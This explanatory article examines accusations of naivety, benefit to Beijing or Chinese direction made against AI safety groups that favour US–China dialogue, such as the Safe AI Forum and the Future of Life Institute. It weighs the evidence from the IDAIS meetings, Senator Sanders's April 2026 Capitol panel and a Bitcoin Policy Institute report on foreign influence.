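# Accusations of naivety and Chinese influence against AI safety groups that favour cooperation with China

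## Which groups are accused, and of what?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each government is suspicious of the other's progress. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to slow Chinese developers. Some AI safety organisations, which work to prevent accidents and deliberate misuse involving powerful AI systems, argue that the two countries must still talk about the dangers they share. Some organise meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, while others fund such meetings or argue for them in public. Here, "dialogue group" means any of these organisations, and "Chinese partner" means a scientist, institute or company in China that takes part in the meetings.

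Critics in Washington and elsewhere accuse dialogue groups of misjudging the Chinese state, helping it, or taking its money or instructions. Two American non-profits, the Safe AI Forum and the Future of Life Institute, are especially exposed to these accusations because their contacts with Chinese scientists are regular and public. The Safe AI Forum organises a series of scientists' meetings, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns against a race to build ever more powerful AI.

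### Why hold unofficial talks with China?

A track II dialogue is a conversation between people who do not officially represent their governments. Track I is ordinary diplomacy. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an issue brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also mentions a middle form, track 1.5, in which some officials join an unofficial meeting.

The first argument for such talks with China is that borders give little protection against an AI accident. If a company in Shanghai or California built a system it could not control, people in both countries could be among the victims. The race between the two countries adds to the danger. Guest and Williams point out that resources a developer spends on safety cannot also go towards making its systems more capable, so a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. They expect fairly modest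 results from unofficial talks: shared lessons on testing models before release, some agreement on "red lines" that no developer should cross, and perhaps the groundwork for an international body like the UN's climate panel.

The American and Chinese governments held their first round of official talks in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Advocates of track II talks can read this as a reason to let scientists meet without negotiators, while sceptics can read it as a sign of what Beijing wants from any conversation about AI safety. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the start of a new official dialogue in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

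### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most prominent track II series on extreme AI risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

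AI scientists from China and the West met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. (The organisers' page carries the date 31 October; ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October.) Nineteen people signed a statement, which is reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They warned that future systems might escape human control altogether, and asked governments to restrain "reckless competition" and set up an international process for coordination.

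The second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the red lines that later statements refer back to. The signatories wanted a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Signatories from Chinese industry included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, "expressed enthusiasm". No independent record of that conversation is public, and the officials' reported enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

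When the participants met in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, they turned to enforcement. Gardels prints their three recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. States should create an international body that brings together national AI safety authorities and ensures that each country adopts minimum measures such as model registration. Developers should have to show their own government that a system will not cross the red lines. Governments, companies and philanthropists should fund independent research on safety and verification, with funding eventually reaching a third of AI research and development spending. Verification would let one state check another's claims, for instance through outside audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. Gardels compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957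 and contributed to several arms control treaties. He has ties to the meeting's host, the Berggruen Institute, which publishes his magazine.

The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive the people who supervise them. The longest list of signatories, 32 names, appears in International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and an employee of the American AI company Anthropic, together with two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, for red lines that an international body could verify, and for systems that are safe by design. Again the participants met senior Chinese officials afterwards. The timing helped: the World AI Conference opened in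 the same city the next day, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes that conference as an event with strong political backing. (Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise whose founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.)

A fifth meeting, on a narrower subject, followed in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The participants warned that terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors would soon be able to use AI for cyberattacks and, somewhat later, for biological attacks. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), gives the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. It also proposes legally binding capability thresholds, above which a developer would have to test a model and delay its release.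 Concordia AI reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the aim of the official talks in similar terms, so on this point the scientists want what the US administration says it wants.

The series included sessions with officials in Beijing and Shanghai, which bring it close to track 1.5 diplomacy, and an outsider may fairly ask who was persuading whom. But neither the Venice recommendations nor the London statement contains a request to loosen US export controls, the concession the Chinese delegation sought in Geneva.

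### Who runs and pays for the series

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) organises the dialogues. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it after working on the first meeting. Before that, Heide studied Chinese technology policy at places including the Mercator Institute for China Studies, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*. SAIF's *Our mission* lists AI governance research, workshops and advice to other non-profits among the group's activities.

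People easily confuse FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, with SAIF because SAIF began inside it. From 2023 FAR.AI was SAIF's fiscal sponsor. SAIF was not yet a legal entity, so FAR.AI held its money and handled its administration. SAIF then obtained charitable status in the United States and left. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* announced on 1 May 2025 that the move was complete, although another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, puts it in the second half of 2024. The two organisations remain close. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity and signed each of the first four IDAIS statements.

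American philanthropy has paid for much of this work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, recommended two grants for SAIF totalling $1,167,513, according to a record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026. The organisers say SAIF takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. These records do not show how SAIF and its Chinese co-hosts split the costs of the Shanghai meeting.

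### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is older, richer and more political. It dates from 2014, has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe, and became widely known in 2023 for an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. Elon Musk was an early donor, but most of FLI's wealth comes from a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million, and FLI's *Finances* describes it as unconditional. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that Buterin has since said the gift does not mean he agrees with FLI's current political stance.

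FLI's contacts with Chinese scientists go mainly through its president, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements of IDAIS, which FLI does not run. In April 2026 he also spoke with Chinese scientists on a panel at the US Capitol (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026).

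FLI also argues for cooperation in its own name. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024), writing as its policy director, rejected the view that the United States must beat China to artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work. He argued that no country wins by building such a system first if nobody can reliably control it, and that if it does confer a decisive military advantage, a rival that expects to lose may attack before it is finished. Brakel granted that cooperation would be foolish if China meant to race ahead regardless, but he wrote that cautious voices in Beijing seemed to be prevailing "for now", citing Yao and others as examples. Critics who think FLI naive have to dispute that judgement about Beijing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another American safety group, makes a similar judgement in *Promising Signals on AI Governance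 from China* (2026), which collects remarks by Chinese leaders in favour of coordination.

### The Chinese partners

The same small group of people appears repeatedly at these meetings. The signatures below come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety's lists for its first four meetings.

| Chinese partner | Position | Statements signed, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a co-host in 2025 | All four |
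| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | All four |
| Xue Lan | Director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
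| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-host in 2025 | None listed; attended Shanghai |

The Beijing Academy has been "closely involved" in the series as an institution, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. A newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), represents China in exchanges with foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regards its creation as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risk. Some of these partners are close to the state. Fu Ying is a retired diplomat, and Brakel himself describes Xue Lan as president of the state's expert committee on AI governance.

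### Three terms that critics use

United front work is the Chinese Communist Party's practice of winning over people and organisations outside the Party so that they serve its aims. A foreign scientist may be a target of this work without knowing it or changing any opinions because of it.

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state policy of moving technology and expertise between civilian bodies and the armed forces. Because of this policy, critics do not accept that what is discussed with a civilian university will stay out of the military's hands.

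The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law, requires people who act politically in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government or political party, to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship. The law covers them only if they act at the principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. They need not be paid, but agreeing with a foreign government does not by itself make someone its agent.

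### Naivety, benefit and direction

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the accusations. An American safety group invites a professor from a Beijing university to a workshop in Washington. The professor tells the audience, which includes congressional staff, that export controls make AI more dangerous and that the United States should lift them.

The *naivety charge* is that the hosts misjudge the Chinese state's aims or ideology. On this view, they mistook the professor's concern about safety for Beijing's, when Beijing wants the chips. To support the charge, a critic must show from the hosts' publications or briefing notes what they believed, and from Party documents, spending or conduct in negotiations that the belief is false. The charge is weak if the hosts knew what the professor would say and had invited a defender of export controls to reply, however bad Beijing's intentions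 are.

The *benefit charge* is that the workshop helped Beijing, whatever its hosts intended. Evidence would be a congressional office that changed its position afterwards, or a technical method that a Chinese laboratory picked up in the discussion. The critic also needs to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the workshop, and to consider what the American side gained, since a meeting can help both countries. Guest and Williams mention a common version of this complaint, that the United States has to make concessions to China merely to get a dialogue. That is a reasonable worry about governments, but to apply it to a private group, the critic would have to name the concession and show that the group helped to bring it about.

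The *direction charge* is that Chinese money or instructions steer the group. The evidence would be bank records, contracts, messages or testimony, plus a link between them and what the group did. Suppose the professor's university paid for his flight. That would show that the university wanted him in Washington, but not who chose the subject of his talk. If the university had paid the hosts and asked them to put export controls on the programme, the critic would have a serious case, and the hosts might have had to register under FARA. Even a large donation doesn't by itself show that the donor steers the group. Buterin, for example, gave FLI most of its fortune but disagrees with what it now does.

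Critics often make all three charges together, but proof of one is not proof of another. A group can trust Beijing too much without changing anything in Washington. Another may judge the Party realistically and still accidentally reveal something useful to a Chinese laboratory. Evidence of naivety even somewhat weakens the charge of direction, because people who sincerely believe what they say about China need no instructions to say it. The consequences also differ. Naivety is an error of judgement that critics can answer with argument, and a group whose meetings accidentally help Beijing can change its agenda or guest list. Someone who wilfully fails to register as a foreign agent, however, commits a crime.

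## What happened when Senator Sanders put Chinese and American scientists on one panel?

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, discussed the dangers of advanced AI at the US Capitol with two researchers from North American universities and two from Beijing, who joined by video. Before the event began, the Treasury Secretary, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee and several conservative outlets had condemned it. The dispute is the most public example so far of the accusations against people who want to talk to China about AI.

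### A bill, a summit and four guests

Sanders already had a reputation for wanting to slow the industry down. On 25 March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules for AI. According to Fox News, his office said the bill was meant to slow AI development. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the proposal "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge.

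President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at a summit in Beijing in mid-May. Sanders wanted AI on the agenda, and the two governments were considering it.

Sanders's North American guests were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who had recently founded a non-profit called Evitable. His Chinese guests were Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, both veterans of the IDAIS meetings. The Chinese guests joined at seven in the morning, Beijing time. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was streamed live, Broadband Breakfast reported. Most of the people in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

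Sanders convened and chaired the event himself, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue directs. On the panel, Xue thanked Sanders for inviting him. Published accounts do not name any AI safety group as organiser or sponsor, or identify who suggested the Chinese speakers. Tegmark could have made the introductions. He and Zeng had both signed the first IDAIS statement, and Zeng said on the panel that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But these connections do not show that FLI planned the event, let alone that anyone in China did.

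The speakers seem to have received some questions in advance. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance published a text of Xue's answers in which Sanders asks him about geopolitical rivalry, "the big elephant in the room". The full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes Xue's answer but not that question. Panel organisers often share questions beforehand, so this was probably ordinary preparation.

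### Objections before the event

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has a large part in the administration's AI policy, objected on X. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* has the fullest text of his post. Bessent wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the late socialist president of Venezuela, for economic advice. He added that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. His complaint is closest to the benefit charge, because he feared that foreigners would gain a say over American rules. He did not claim that Sanders misread Beijing or took orders from it. His jibe about Chávez hints at sympathy with hostile socialist governments, but it has no bearing on AI.

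Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was milder. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's worries about AI but thought them overstated, and that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. This charge of naivety accepts Sanders's motives but objects to his choice of partners. Sobolik also treats two academics as if they were the Party, and gives no argument for doing so in the remarks that Fox printed.

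Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, gave a more specific reason. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and had restricted the founders from leaving the country during the review. Harrigan asked, in effect, why the United States should offer a seat at the table to a government that guards its own AI so closely. Unlike most of the critics, he cited a real example of Chinese conduct. It shows that China competes hard over companies and talent, but it is weaker evidence of whether Chinese scientists would be honest about accidents.

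Fox News itself wrote that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" while promoting policies that would hold America back. This is the charge that his policies would benefit China, and most of the evidence for it concerned the data-centre bill. Warner had already made the same charge against the bill without mentioning Chinese scientists, and Sanders had announced the bill a month before the scientists appeared. Whether a moratorium would help China does not depend on whether Sanders spoke to Xue. Sanders's office had not answered Fox's request for comment by the time of publication.

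Stoll went further in the Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Her article, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, described a campaign by Sanders "and his Chinese allies", which suggests a joint operation and comes closer to alleging Chinese direction. She pointed to Tsinghua's work with the Chinese government and military, and to cyber-espionage in 2018 against organisations in Alaska. But she did not connect Xue or Zeng with the espionage, and reported no payment or instruction to Sanders or anyone else on the panel.

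Stoll also quoted two technology investors. Marc Andreessen called the Chinese involvement "concerning". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, said China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back, and that it was hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or just naive.

The harshest words came from Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee. He said that Sanders "embraces Chinese communism", called him "a threat to national security" and mentioned Sanders's visit to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. *House Intelligence Chair Calls Bernie Sanders A 'Threat To National Security'* (2026), published by Crooks and Liars, a left-wing blog hostile to Crawford, quotes the remarks from a video clip. They apparently come from a Fox Business interview, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders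 a National Security Threat*. Crawford's accusation of disloyalty resembles the direction charge, but he named no money, instruction or contact with a Chinese official. Nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that they rest on secret intelligence, though they may sound as if they do because his committee has access to it.

All these critics spoke before the panel began, so they were judging a guest list and a title. That is fair enough if the objection is to the guests, but their statements cannot be evidence of how the Chinese speakers used the occasion.

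### What the speakers said

Sanders began by comparing the AI industry to "a runaway train with no brakes". He then asked whether scientists exaggerate when they give a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Nobody on the panel thought they did. Tegmark put the risk to civilisation from unregulated development well above 20%, and Krueger put it above 50% if governments do nothing.

Zeng agreed that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. He cited the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found in mathematics and computation, and said that perfectly safe AI may be impossible, so researchers can only hope to make it as safe as they can. But he openly disagreed with Krueger's gloomier forecasts. Zeng thought people might still build a "super altruistic" AI, and said he was not against powerful AI as such.

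Xue spoke mostly about institutions. He called international efforts to govern AI fragmented, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, slow regulation and rivalry between the great powers. When Sanders asked what China was doing, Xue described a layered system of principles, general laws, rules for particular technologies and voluntary company pledges. He said this system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there", but supported AI development in a balanced way.

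His most quoted remark was that people should drop the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He said that many of the leading companies now come from those two countries, but that a disruptive invention elsewhere could change that. He described the real contest as a global one to build safe, reliable and useful models. He proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese scientists could develop safety standards and protocols together. He also proposed joint help for countries without advanced AI.

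Xue's argument that the United States and China are not in a race is weak. They could be racing each other now even if a newcomer may one day overtake both. The claim is also convenient for Beijing, since much of the case for US export controls rests on rivalry with China. A sceptical American on the panel could have pressed Xue on it, but none did.

Tegmark gave two answers to the argument that American rules would hand victory to Beijing. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* quotes the first, which he gave after Sanders asked about laws to protect children. Tegmark told the story of a boy who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, and said it made "absolutely no sense" to "legalize this kind of evil for profit because China". This reply is persuasive about child safety, but it doesn't address the worry that limits on the most powerful systems would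 make the United States lose a military or economic lead.

Tegmark's second answer met the naivety charge directly, because it did not depend on Chinese goodwill. He said that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew that the other did not want to die in a nuclear war. Similarly, he argued, once security officials in Washington and Beijing understand that whoever first builds superintelligence will lose control of it, each government will have its own reason not to build it and to stop others from doing so. The argument does require Chinese leaders to share Tegmark's view of the danger. A government that expected to control the system would still want to build it first, and Tegmark did not explain how either side would check that the other had stopped.

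Krueger replied that the US government had never tried. He did not believe it had ever told China that AI was out of hand and had to stop. He is probably right that it has never made such a request, but the American side did want to discuss extreme risks at the Geneva talks in 2024.

No speaker at the 29 April panel mentioned export controls, and Sanders did not ask the Chinese guests about surveillance, censorship or the armed forces. A reader commenting under Pekingnology's transcript regretted that nobody had discussed how political elites might use AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

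### Reactions and replies

WSJ Free Expression's *Bernie the Dupe* afterwards made the plainest charge of naivety. It granted that AI gives cause for anxiety but called this no reason to trust the Chinese Communist Party, which uses advanced technology to repress minorities and watch everyone else. A similar column, quoted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing*, compared Sanders to Henry Wallace, a former vice president who the columnist said was fooled by the Soviets. The record of repression is a good reason to distrust Beijing, but Sanders had not asked anyone to trust it. Like Tegmark, he used the Cold War to argue that enemies can share an interest in survival. His critics would have had a stronger case if they had asked how he meant to verify a treaty.

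Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the idea "crazy" because of China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft, according to Fox's *McCormick Calls Sanders AI Cooperation With China Crazy*. The panel was a public discussion of regulation and philosophy, so there was little to steal. His fear would be serious if the participants had exchanged technical secrets.

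Others argued that the panel served Beijing, whatever Sanders intended. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* discussed the event alongside Chinese state media stories about how much electricity American data centres use, and argued that China gains whenever one of those centres is not built. Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) objected to giving a platform to "representatives from our greatest adversary". Soon afterwards Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Bessent, published a report for the Bitcoin Policy Institute that alleged Chinese influence over opposition to data centres.

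Most of this was aimed at Sanders, but The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers* extended it to Tegmark, FLI and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much work on AI safety. It claimed that Sanders, Tegmark, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Chinese officials were all converging on the same demand, to halt American progress. The transcript does not support this. Zeng supported stopping superintelligence, but for everyone, and Xue did not ask the United States to slow down. Tegmark and Krueger were the speakers who most wanted a slowdown. Bannon's aims are also very different from Beijing's. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that at an FLI assembly in Washington in September 2026 he demanded curbs on any exchange of chips or knowledge with China and the removal of Chinese nationals from American laboratories.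 An organisation under Chinese direction would be unlikely to invite him to speak.

Sanders had already answered Bessent and Andreessen on the afternoon of the panel. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, then leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on safety. This answers anyone who objects to all contact, but the comparison with Trump does not address Bessent's narrower complaint about foreigners advising on American law. The next day, Sanders wrote that he could not understand how anyone could ignore the scientists' warnings about the danger.

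The journalist Robert Wright questioned the critics' motives in NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. One of the most active critics was Nathan Leamer, who had mocked Sanders for letting members of "CCP-controlled organizations" join by video. Leamer runs the advocacy group Build American AI, and Wright traced its backing to a political fund whose donors include Lonsdale, Andreessen's investment firm and the president of OpenAI. Wright thinks the industry calls its opponents unpatriotic because the tactic discourages both treaties and domestic regulation. He conceded that Leamer is no Joseph McCarthy and has not tried to get anyone fired. The donors' interest is worth knowing, but neither it nor Xue's state post proves their arguments wrong.

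Some safety advocates kept their distance from Sanders's tone. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and works with conservative audiences, told Axios that Washington must talk to China "from a position of strength" and that the Chinese Communist Party is "obviously" an adversary. Sanders also drew criticism from the left. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked his "descent into doomerism", but they raised no objection over China in their announcement of the episode.

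On the Chinese side, the newsletter Pekingnology responded to the press coverage by publishing the transcript so that readers could judge what the guests had said. Xue's institute celebrated "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars". In its report, the institute also credited him with proposing mutual recognition of standards and shared monitoring of risks, which goes beyond what he said in the transcript. The appearance at the US Capitol brought the institute some prestige, the only benefit to a Chinese partner that the public record clearly supports.

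### Does hearing a state-linked adviser differ from being advised by one?

Bessent's post rests on the reasonable principle that people with duties to a rival state should not shape American law. Whether Sanders breached it depends on what his audience knew about the guests, what the guests recommended and what he did afterwards.

Sanders introduced Xue as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as a member. The Dossier later presented Xue's post as an important detail, but Sanders had announced it in the first few minutes. A private adviser can hide an interest from the public, but viewers of this panel knew Xue's and Zeng's positions and could discount what they said. Opponents could also quote their remarks back at them.

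The two Chinese academics described Chinese rules because Sanders asked about them, and they recommended joint work on standards. Neither told the United States in any detail how to regulate AI. Tegmark gave the concrete advice on American law: he wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling their products, as sandwich shops and drug makers must. The Washington Post said in an editorial, quoted by Pekingnology, that the two academics had made the case for involving the United Nations. In the transcript, Xue lists UN bodies among existing efforts, then says those efforts are not effective enough.

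The event's weakness was its choice of speakers. All four agreed that the danger was grave and that the two countries should cooperate, and Sanders was not a hostile chairman. A public discussion protects listeners only if somebody asks awkward questions, and a defender of export controls or a specialist on the Chinese military could have asked them. Without one, Xue's account of a balanced Chinese system went unchallenged. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that Chinese advisers were steering a senator, but it has some merit as a criticism of how he ran the discussion.

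Sanders's later conduct fits this reading. On 11 May, shortly before the summit, he published three requests to Trump and Xi in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He asked them to let top scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour, to make sure that AI models are safe and effective, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. The first request resembles Xue's idea of scientists working together in safe zones. If Xue influenced any of the requests, it was most likely this one. But scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing had proposed red lines two years earlier, with Western signatories, and Xue had not asked for a treaty banning superintelligence during the panel. Sanders also stayed in touch with Tegmark and invited him to a private Senate briefing in September, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private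 Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

In mid-May Bessent announced that the two governments would discuss how to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He said the talks were possible only because the United States was "in the lead", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. He also spoke of seeking the most innovation together with the highest level of safety, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The talks are consistent with his objection in April if he was objecting to letting foreigners influence American rules, not to discussing AI safety with China.

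## Is there evidence that Chinese money or instructions reach AI safety groups?

The prominent accusers have not published evidence that any dialogue group takes Chinese money or follows Chinese instructions. The reports and congressional letters that spread the accusation in 2026 mostly concern opponents of AI data centres, some of whom receive money from an American socialist living in Shanghai. The accusation extends to dialogue groups mainly because two Chinese academics spoke on Senator Sanders's panel at the Capitol.

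People often confuse local campaigns against data centres with AI safety dialogue groups because both get called "anti-AI". Residents who fight a data centre usually complain about electricity bills and water, while dialogue groups want governments to agree on limits for dangerous systems. If Beijing secretly paid for a residents' campaign, that would be a scandal, but it wouldn't be evidence of who pays for the scientists' meetings.

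### The Bitcoin Policy Institute report

The accusers rely mainly on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on 18 May 2026. The institute promotes Bitcoin and wants the United States to lead the world in computing infrastructure. The author, Sam Lyman, used to be Treasury Secretary Bessent's chief speechwriter and earlier worked for Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. Lyman accepts that Americans have legitimate worries about water, energy costs and the power grid, but argues that foreigners are shaping the campaign against data centres by three routes.

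| Route | Money, according to Lyman | Main organisations he names | Link to China that he offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state media | No sum given | CGTN, China Daily and Global Times; Russia's RT | The Chinese outlets openly speak for the state or the Party |
| The Singham network | About $278 million to six US non-profits, 2017–2023 | CodePink, the People's Forum, Tricontinental, BreakThrough News, Peoples Dispatch | Neville Roy Singham lives in Shanghai, and his groups' output resembles Beijing's |
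| European billionaires' foundations | More than $2 billion to US advocacy groups | Wyss Foundation, Berger Action Fund, Oak Foundation | None for Hansjörg Wyss; Oak has paid for environmental work connected with China |

The evidence about state media is solid, since the outlets publish under their own names. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising electricity prices in parts of the United States, and China Daily ran a similar story in March 2026. Meanwhile, the Chinese state pays up to half of its own data centre operators' energy costs. Lyman thinks this contrast "gives the operation away". It suggests that Beijing would like Americans to dislike data centres, but it doesn't suggest that Chinese state media caused that dislike. Domino Theory reports that Samm Sacks, who studies US–China technology policy, told Semafor that Chinese state media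 are probably exploiting stories that already circulate in the United States.

Singham's case is more serious. He sold his consulting company, Thoughtworks, for $785 million in 2017 and moved his business operations to Shanghai at around the same time. The New York Times investigated his non-profits in 2023 and called them part of a "global web of Chinese propaganda". He is married to Jodie Evans, a co-founder of the anti-war group CodePink. According to a letter from Cotton (2025), the Republican senator who later took up the AI accusations, CodePink has received more than $1.4 million from sources linked to Singham since 2017, about a quarter of its funding. CodePink used to criticise Beijing's human rights record strongly, but softened its position after the money began to arrive.

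Large payments, shared staff and offices, and a change of position after the money arrived are reasonable evidence that Singham influences the groups he funds. It is less clear whether the Chinese government directs him. According to Fox News, he has denied working with it. In May, the outlet asked him and the organisations named in Lyman's report for comment, and none replied.

The network publishes arguments that Beijing likes. Tricontinental, a Marxist think tank, has written against US chip restrictions since 2021. A 2023 newsletter opened with a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's attack on US export controls, and in March 2026 Tricontinental argued that China was already overcoming them. On the same day, its sister outlet Peoples Dispatch attacked the use of Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's software in the war on Iran. Lyman treats the shared date as a likely sign of coordination,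 but two articles on different subjects are weak evidence of a joint plan, and two outlets with the same backer could coordinate without Beijing's help. The attack on the use of Claude also fits poorly with the idea that Singham's groups and the dialogue groups belong to one campaign, since an Anthropic employee signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai.

The third route has the largest sums and the weakest connection to China. Wyss is Swiss. Alan Parker, who founded the Oak Foundation, is a British billionaire who moved to Geneva. Lyman links Oak to China because it gave money to environmental organisations, including one based in Beijing, to reduce the carbon emissions of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas building programme. In that case money went from Europe to Beijing, but the charge that China directs AI safety groups requires money, or at least instructions, to come from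 China.

The $2 billion figure is also misleading for AI, because it covers years of grants to all kinds of American advocacy groups. Lyman writes that "a significant portion" now reaches the organisations behind the campaign against data centres, but the only total he gives for such organisations is $39 million, equal to about 2% of the $2 billion. Twelve of them received that money from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish, and he does not show that the donors gave it for work on data centres.

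Lyman's most detailed example has no Chinese link. It begins with a grant of $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which was one of more than 230 organisations that signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a national moratorium on new data centres. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill 107 days later. Lyman finds the speed suspicious, but a coalition that asks for a law hopes a sympathetic politician will respond within a few months.

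### What the report contains about AI safety

In the text on the institute's website, Lyman does not name any dialogue group as a recipient of Chinese money. He doesn't mention the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) or Max Tegmark, who sat on the Capitol panel. He names the AI Now Institute, which published a toolkit for local campaigns against data centres, but he describes this "intellectual layer" of the movement as domestic.

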